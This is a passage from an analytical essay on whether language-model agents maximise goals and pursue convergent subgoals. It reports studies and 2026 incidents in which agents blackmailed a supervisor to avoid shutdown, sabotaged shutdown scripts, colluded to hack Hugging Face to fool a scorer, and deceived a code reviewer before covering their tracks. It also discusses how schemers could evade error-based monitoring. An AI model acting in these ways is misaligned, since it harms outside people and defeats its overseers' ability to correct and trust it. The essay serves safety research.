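Here *R* is the model's result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the result the model would get by making full use of its abilities. The score is 1 if the model makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it does no better than chance. Because *R*\* depends on the model's own abilities, a model that is poor at building can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

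In one of their tasks, a model has to choose two blocks from a set to build the tallest tower it can. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. When the set has five blocks, two picked at random come to 15 cm on average, and the best two come to 17.5 cm. If a model measures well enough to average 17 cm but averages only 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

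The researchers estimated *R*\* by testing each skill separately. For the tower, they asked the model only to work out the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that carefully throughout the task. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two equal towers, sometimes with random disruptions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got a reading of 11.32 cm for one of them, though no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote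 that it should probably take several measurements, but it continued without taking them.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, and mostly also in a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. Goal-directedness also differed from skill. GPT-4o was excellent at building a specified arrangement when that was its whole task, but no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell well short of what it could have achieved.

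These results count against the claim that agents maximise, at least for goals a user gives them. A defender could say that the models were weighing the effort of measuring against the height of the tower. Everitt and colleagues accept something close to this. They measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and training may also have given the models a tendency to keep answers short or finish quickly. But unless someone separately estimates the weight models give to saving effort, adding it to the utility function only redescribes the lack of effort. The estimate of *R*\* also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones, and that they know how the parts fit together. The researchers checked the second assumption by reading the models' reasoning, and had to give a hint in some tasks.

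The scores don't cover models trained to reason at length, which have since become standard. These models were left out because they often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. A high score also wouldn't show which goal a system has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success at a task becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems improve, since a system with other goals may find it useful to behave well. The paper therefore examines models' internal representations as well as their behaviour.

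### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Another way to look for unintended goals is to study what goes wrong. If a model pursues the wrong goal consistently, it should tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

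Error-incoherence = Variance / (Bias² + Variance)

A model with squared bias 0.30 and variance 0.10 has an error-incoherence of 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. A model with squared bias 0.04 and variance 0.06 has an error-incoherence of 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60, although its total error is a quarter as large. A higher score therefore means that a model's errors are less consistent, not that the model is worse.

When the tasks are software tests that a program either passes or fails, error-incoherence is the chance that a fresh attempt would pass a test the agent has just failed. Suppose an agent passes a test in a fraction *p* of its attempts. Its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which add up to an error of 1 − *p*. The error-incoherence is then *p*.

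The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. The questions covered science (from the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge (MMLU), programming (SWE-bench), and matters such as whether a model minds being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they used a probability-based version of the formula, and two other versions gave similar results.

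Their clearest finding is that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but had much higher error-incoherence. A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked an open question about being disconnected.

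The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions and equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

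Averaging several attempts reduces variance but doesn't change bias. The researchers confirmed this with o4-mini, using 320 answers to each GPQA question. If the second model in the example above averaged six independent attempts, its variance would fall from 0.06 to 0.01 and its error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.20. But an agent usually can't average over several attempts once it has sent an email or cancelled a booking.

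Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Can errors reveal a model's goals?

The forum writer RobertM objected to this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He pointed out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely competent but have an error-incoherence of almost 1, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would score 0. He also thought that the paper conflated failures of ability with failures of propensity. A small network that strays from the route to the lowest point does so because it lacks the ability to follow it, not because it has a different goal.

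Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that the measure concerns the kind of error a system makes, independent of how often it errs. Developers work hard to reduce their models' total error but do little to control how it divides into bias and variance. He would also rather have a model whose unintended goals differed from one run to the next than one that always pursued the same unintended goal, which is a fair reason to care about the measure. Another of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more exact. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" where the current paper uses "error-incoherence".

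They also disagreed about model size. RobertM thought that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the relevant experiments, while by Sohl-Dickstein's count, the more intelligent systems made less consistent errors in two of three settings. One of those two was a survey in which people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models, so it measures opinions about intelligence and coherence. Because of how error-incoherence is calculated, an agent's score can also rise or fall without any change in its goals. If an agent improves from passing a test 10% of the time to passing it 90% of the time, its error-incoherence on that test rises from 0.1 to 0.9. But if it learns to pass all its tests except a few that it always fails, its score falls to 0.

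The finding about reasoning length is more stable, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that more of the possible answers to a question can look plausible after a long chain of reasoning than after a short one. The link between longer reasoning and less consistent errors might then come from the questions rather than the models. The link could still be used to predict errors, but it would be weaker evidence that long reasoning makes a model lose track of its goal. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that a single score can combine failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

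A deeper problem is that the measure compares answers with a target the researchers chose. If the correct action is never to cancel, the office assistant that cancels the colleague's booking in 12% of runs has an error-incoherence of 0.88, which suggests that its failures are almost random. But it mostly cancels when its reasoning starts with the user's deadline, and in those runs it may be deliberately trying to get the room. An assistant could also get the room every time but vary which improper method it used. Its errors would then look inconsistent if researchers scored its methods, but perfectly consistent if they scored the results.

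RobertM complained that the paper largely ignores deceptive schemers, which hide their goals from their developers. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would appear as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome that nobody intended. This is true of a schemer that does the same thing every time, but one that sabotaged a program in one run out of ten to avoid attention would have an error-incoherence of 0.9. A schemer that behaved perfectly during testing would make no errors to analyse. A commenter on RobertM's post noted that the best strategy in many games is to act at random, so varied behaviour can be part of a very good plan.

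Another commenter defended the research by arguing that a competent system with the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way, because it knows which action best serves that goal. Mostly scattered errors would then be some evidence that a model is not such a system. This seems right for the models and tasks that Hägele and colleagues studied, where nothing suggested that a model had a reason to hide or vary its behaviour. Scattered errors are much weaker evidence about systems capable enough to have such a reason.

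Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two parts, one for the distance between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and one for the distance between that objective and what the developers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear correct answers. They worry that the second part would come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. As it improved, an office assistant rewarded only for getting rooms would make fewer random mistakes and would more reliably cancel colleagues' bookings to get them.

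## Do agents adopt convergent subgoals in tests and in use?

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is about subgoals that serve almost any end, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. An assistant that cancels bookings whenever this gets its user a room has learned a means to only one kind of end. Since 2025, researchers have put language-model agents in situations where they could pursue convergent subgoals. In July 2026, agents under test also acted against real companies and people, giving investigators a record of unscripted behaviour.

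### Telling a means from an accident

If an agent avoids shutdown as a means to an end, an observer should be able to identify that end. The agent should also avoid shutdown more often when staying on is more useful to that end. And its behaviour should stay the same when the wording changes but its end and options do not. This last test needs care because some changes of wording also change the end. If the user politely reminds the office assistant to get the room, its task stays the same. But if the user adds that it must stop at once when asked, its goal has changed, and even a perfect maximiser would act differently.

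The same behaviour could have other causes. The agent may be trying to do what the user wants, but guess wrongly which of two conflicting instructions matters more. It may treat the situation as a story or a puzzle and play the part that seems to fit. It may imitate the scheming machines in its training text, or the other agents around it. Or the behaviour may be chance, since a model that picks its words at random will occasionally do almost anything. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, since an agent that has misread its instructions may still plan very well for the wrong end.

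### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025, Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a set of experiments on 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. The models had access to a fictional company's emails. In the best-known scenario, which Thorstad describes, the emails revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In another scenario, which Anthropic's researchers called "highly improbable", an executive was trapped in a room with falling oxygen and temperature. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), models often failed to report the emergency, which would have been lethal.

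Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or corporate espionage when this was necessary for their goals, according to Anthropic's summary, quoted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Anthropic attributed this behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion or error. It knew of no such case in real use at the time.

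The models' behaviour in these experiments partly meets the tests for means-ends reasoning. The blackmail served an obvious end, and warnings in the prompt against harmful behaviour did not eliminate it. Some models also resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but had no conflict with the company over goals. This is some evidence that they acted to stay in operation for reasons beyond the assigned task, although a model might have expected its replacement to do the work less well.

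However, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that the researchers deliberately removed less harmful options. In Carlsmith's framework, this lowered the value of the agent's best harmless alternative. Suppose an agent values staying on at 1 and being shut down at 0, dislikes blackmail enough to subtract 0.4, and thinks blackmail has an 80% chance of working. Blackmail is then worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the only alternative is to accept shutdown, the agent blackmails the supervisor. If it could appeal to another manager with an even chance of success, appealing would be worth 0.5, so it would appeal instead. An agent could therefore blackmail people in nearly every run of the experiment but almost never in an ordinary office.

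Role-play is also hard to rule out. The affair's only purpose in the scenario is to provide material for blackmail, and a reader of thrillers would expect the blackmail to follow. If agents choose by completing familiar patterns, as Leibo and colleagues propose, a model could write out a blackmailer's reasoning because characters in such stories reason that way. The written reasoning would look the same if the model were instead working out how to achieve its goal.

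*Narration-of-Thought* (June 2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios with models from several developers. Every model clearly refused to take part in espionage. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the models also refused to blackmail. When the researchers asked for a longer, narrated form of reasoning, many of the blackmail runs reached the length limit before the model announced a decision, but up to that point the models were rejecting blackmail in their reasoning.

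Newer models may really be less willing to blackmail people. They may also recognise scenarios that have been public for a year, and *Narration-of-Thought* acknowledges that a real test would need harder and less familiar ones. The repeat was also small, with three runs of the blackmail scenario for each reasoning model under ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A model that blackmailed people in 30% of runs would have about a one-in-three chance of not doing so in any of the three. Even reliable refusal would be compatible with means-ends reasoning, since training could have made a model more averse to blackmail without making it any worse at judging what blackmail would achieve.

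### Maths problems and a shutdown script

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would resist shutdown in a setting with no affair to exploit and no victim. As Thorstad explains, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and a model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model received a message that running the command again would trigger a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

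The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When they were instructed to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when also instructed to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown had priority over any other instruction.

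Thorstad doesn't find the first result surprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophic risk: the task involved no serious harm, the evidence comes from a single study of a single task, the problem lay largely with one of the thirteen models, and clearer instructions could reduce it further. His third reason applies only after the researchers told models to comply. Without that instruction, three models resisted nearly every time, and they were the most capable ones, as we would expect from Bostrom's thesis.

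Rajamanoharan and Nanda did the further work on instructions in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They rebuilt the environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times in each version. They counted the model as complying only if its next action was to run the command that would shut it down. With the original instructions, it did this 7% of the time. In many of the other runs, it tried to submit its answers early, save its results or find out what the script did. This standard is much stricter than Palisade's, since a model that saved its results before shutting itself down would fail it. The 93% of runs that failed therefore aren't comparable to the 88% to 95% in the earlier study.

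When the researchers warned Gemini in advance that a shutdown message might come and that it must comply, immediate compliance rose to 84%. Some of the other 16% of runs included sabotage, such as trying to disable or rename the script. The researchers then told the model that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions and that complying meant running the command. They explained how to comply because the model had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing that this was how to accept shutdown. Compliance rose to 100% and stayed there when they told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. Under the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

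In a control, the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time with the original, unclarified instructions. The table compares what different explanations predict for these versions of the test.

| Explanation | Shutdown would interrupt the task | Shutdown comes after the task | Shutdown clearly has priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on is a means to finishing the task | Resists | Complies | Complies |
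| The instructions are ambiguous | Resists in some runs | Complies | Complies |
| The model takes the warning for a puzzle | Resists in some runs | Complies | Complies |
| The model wants above all to survive | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Resistance happens by chance | Resists at some rate | Resists at the same rate | Resists at the same rate |

The results are strong evidence against both chance and an overriding wish to survive. As Google DeepMind acknowledges, they don't rule out a weak preference for staying on, which instructions can outweigh. They also don't rule out rare failures. If a model resisted in 0.3% of runs, a series of 1,000 runs would contain no resistance about 5% of the time.

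The first two explanations in the table make nearly the same predictions, and they are compatible. Suppose a model can't tell whether the user cares more about the answers or the shutdown, and settles on the answers. Ambiguity then explains which end it adopted, and means-ends reasoning explains why it disabled the script. Palisade's researchers made a similar point in reply, saying that they had never blamed a survival drive and agreed that the models were mostly trying to complete their task. But they disputed that giving shutdown priority eliminates resistance, because it hadn't in their own tests. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts and found that they worked less well than the ones they had written themselves.

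Gemini's written reasoning directly supports the puzzle explanation. In a third of the runs that failed the strict standard under the original instructions, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This rose to 89% among the failures that remained after the advance warning. One reader objected that the warned version wasn't very ambiguous, since a person told to take a maths quiz and to let go of their pen if anyone tried to take it wouldn't hide the pen. The researchers answered that the model seemed to treat the task as an escape room, where a voice announcing that the game will end is usually something to get around. The easy maths and the sudden, dramatic warning fit that explanation. Even if it is right, an agent in real use might also mistake a genuine stop request for part of a game.

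### Narrow and general convergence

In the discussion that followed, one of the researchers distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model sees that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its current task, and acts to stay on. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The researcher thought that instruction-following and narrow convergence fully explained the results, and no longer regarded the test as evidence of the general kind.

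A critic replied that Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments needed only the narrow kind. An agent could receive a different goal in each conversation and work out each time that shutdown would get in the way. It would then consistently act to preserve itself, even if no goal lasted from one conversation to the next. The critic also expected training on longer tasks to strengthen this reasoning, because a model that didn't pursue useful subgoals would perform badly on them.

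The critic is right about the thesis, but the distinction still affects what developers can do. The researcher argued that if an agent's goals come from its instructions, developers can add constraints that take precedence over the task. An agent with such constraints resembles the office assistant that never cancels a booking without asking, however useful cancelling would be.

The dispute is then about how general such a constraint can be. The critic expected that developers would have to name each unwanted behaviour separately, and asked whether a broad instruction to obey the user's intent would have stopped the resistance. The researcher didn't think so, because the model was in a strange situation and the user's intent was unclear to it. This answer is a significant concession, because it suggests that a constraint works when it mentions the behaviour in question, so useful but unwanted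 behaviour could still appear wherever nobody thought to mention it.

Another reader proposed giving a model its goal through training instead of through the prompt, then asking it to shut down. The researchers expected such a model to resist more strongly. This experiment would be closer to the situation Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind, in which the user can't change an agent's end by rewording a request.

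### Instrumental answers during training

If training on results strengthens this kind of reasoning, models should show more of it as reinforcement learning proceeds. He et al. (2025) built the InstrumentalEval benchmark to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of the model, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. Another model judges whether each answer shows the relevant behaviour.

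In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (October 2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson used the benchmark to follow a single model through its training. They chose OLMo-3-7B-Think because its developers had released versions from many points during training. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers to problems in areas such as maths and coding. The table shows the share of tasks on which the judge, GPT-4o, gave a score of at least 0.5 for instrumental behaviour.

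| Point in training | Instrumental answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating good answers | 25.0% | 15.8% to 35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6% to 48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2% to 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2% to 31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3% to 19.7% |

The rate rose and then fell well below its starting point. Between the first and last versions in the table, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental answers and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the fall is probably real. The rise is less certain, and most of it came with preference training, before reinforcement learning began. The rate for the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, which was tested at two points, fell from 35.5%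 to 22.4%. At both points the larger model gave instrumental answers on eight more tasks than the smaller one. Bostrom would predict a difference in this direction, but it is too small to show much.

Many of the prompts come close to asking for the behaviour they test. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks for its planned actions, including any that people might not notice, and whether it would consider subtle approaches. In another, the model must report on a delayed project to a boss who may replace it and cares only about results. A model can easily read these prompts as requests for a story, and it cannot carry out anything it proposes.

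Alparslan and colleagues therefore checked whether the prompts' wording could explain the trend. They labelled each prompt by whether it used harmful language, served a social good, or presented people as obstacles. These labels explained about 15% of the variation in scores. Every version of the model answered the same 76 prompts, so the wording can't explain the trend by itself, though the model's sensitivity to wording may have changed during training.

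Disagreement between judges is a bigger problem. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of answers on average. Agreement was 88% for the final model but only 55% at step 200, barely above the 50% expected by chance, so the table's peak at that step is its least reliable figure. The limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may also have mattered. If later versions reasoned for longer, more of their answers could have been cut off before reaching a plan that a judge would count.

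The results so far count against the forecast that more reinforcement learning always brings more instrumental behaviour. They are weaker evidence against the convergence thesis itself, because training with a program that checks maths answers gives a model no reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. If agents learn whatever means their training rewards, we would expect these subgoals after training on long tasks in which access, time and secrecy improve the result.

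### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents on a long task of that kind caused the most serious incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents problems from a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and was told it would fail if it used any other route. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

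Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct final answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer reached by the wrong method. They hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how to fool it.

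METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participating agents that joined at the busiest time. Each could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts. Shared infrastructure or login credentials were a motive for 66, while 25 were following another agent's assignment and 21 wanted to help other agents.

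Much of this looks like means-ends reasoning. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and more of them joined the attack when it seemed more useful. About 20% of the agents on the message board took part until one confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The proportion then quickly rose above 90%. In a related project, one agent considered an experiment on the scorer that might have helped other agents as well as itself. It estimated that the experiment had a less than 5% chance of helping and perhaps a more than 20% chance of ruining its own result, and decided against it. This is close to an expected-utility calculation, although an agent can write out such a calculation without basing its choice on it.

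The agents also pursued some of the subgoals on Bostrom's list. They sought wider internet access, other people's credentials and administrator rights, and agents with many different targets sought the same things. The convergence thesis predicts this, but the range of ends was narrow because all the agents were trying to pass the same kind of test. Ambiguity is a much weaker explanation here than in the shutdown experiments, because the instructions ruled out other routes and agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope. In the sample that METR checked for this, no agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

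The agents' central belief was false, because OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, and someone who knew only their goal and the real scoring rule would have predicted that they would do so and stop. In Hume's terms, the fault lay in their judgement, but the attack on Hugging Face still happened. To predict what a maximiser will do, we need to know its beliefs as well as its goals.

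The agents showed less self-preservation than is usually predicted. Some risked or ended their own runs to gain information for the others. One agent with a lot of its budget left hesitated, then reasoned that its chance of success was probably already near zero, so the sacrifice was rational. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more time. An agent that values only that its task gets done should behave this way when a successor can do the work better.

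The help agents gave to others working on different tasks is harder to explain. An agent that cared only about its own score would have used the others' discoveries and contributed as little as possible. METR looked for such free-riding and didn't notice any. Agents wrote about helping their peers and the collective, although this wasn't part of their original task. They may have taken messages from other agents as instructions, and one researcher told METR that they had been trained to collaborate in some cases. Many also joined projects without much thought about whether these would help them. Imitation or a habit of cooperating explains this behaviour better than calculations about their own tasks. A defender of the maximiser model could add the other agents' success to each agent's utility function, but only after seeing what they did.

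The agents also behaved differently from one another. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not join it. Another kept using credentials it should not have had but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. A third asked the other agents to consent before it wrote to the owner of a private dataset. Almost all of the agents came from two models, so copies with the same weights and very similar tasks set different limits on what they would do.

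METR's findings about motives are less reliable than its counts of messages. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These copies tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and the investigators had no time to check the classification of motives in detail. The figure of 97 in 100 is therefore rough. The conclusion about the scorer also rests on messages, assignments and projects that people inspected directly.

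### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a second incident on 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

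In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The person reviewing the code rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent acting in a sustained, potentially deceptive way toward a real person without being specifically asked to.

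AISI concludes that the agent did these things to solve the exercise. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the permitted scope. But in other runs an agent acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise as intended, so the usefulness of the behaviour may not fully explain it. In those runs, the agent may have misjudged which route was better, or persisted with one it had already started.

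Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people outside the exercise. AISI explains that it hadn't seemed clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The critic of the shutdown experiments had predicted this gap, in which useful behaviour appears because no instruction mentions it. The Hugging Face attack was worse in this respect, because those agents had an instruction and spent days looking for a way around it. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and it has mixed evidence on whether they thought the situation was fictional, so they may have been role-playing.

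Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 (3%), and the other five models combined had none in 44. With so few runs, a model that behaved this way 5% of the time would still have about a one in ten chance of never doing so in 44 runs. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left accounts and materials that later agents found and used, so a single unusual decision may account for several of the nine.

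It is also hard to tell from a low rate whether the behaviour was planned. Suppose one agent deceives people whenever it sees no other way to succeed, which happens in one run out of ten, and another deceives people at random in one run out of ten. On a harder set of tasks, the first agent's rate could rise to 100%, while the second's would stay at 10%. Mythos 5's error-incoherence on this exercise would be about 0.79, yet in the most serious run it pursued one plan through several setbacks.

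To separate the two kinds of agent, researchers would have to vary how useful the forbidden route is while keeping everything else the same. They could give some agents a solvable exercise and others an identical-looking one with no permitted solution. The Hugging Face incident gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI launched that week. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. These agents weren't typical, because many had reached the board while looking for ways to cheat on impossible tasks, but a forecast based on the overall rate would have badly underestimated how many of them would join.

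According to The Decoder, METR has recorded 44 cases of agents defying what their users wanted, escaping from tests or fabricating results. The cases involve agents from more than one major developer and aren't confined to one exercise. Without knowing how many times agents had the chance to do these things, we can't calculate how often they do them.

Neither incident is much evidence that the agents had goals of their own that would outlast the task. Some of their work remained after a run ended, including notes, accounts and tools they left for others, but it mostly served the same exercise or the same attempt to fool a scorer. Stronger evidence of a lasting goal would be an agent that had already succeeded and still had its access, but kept acquiring credentials or avoiding shutdown. The closest test so far is the control in the shutdown experiments, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini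 shut down every time after submitting their answers. However, those models are older than the ones in the July incidents, and a few maths problems gave them little worth keeping.
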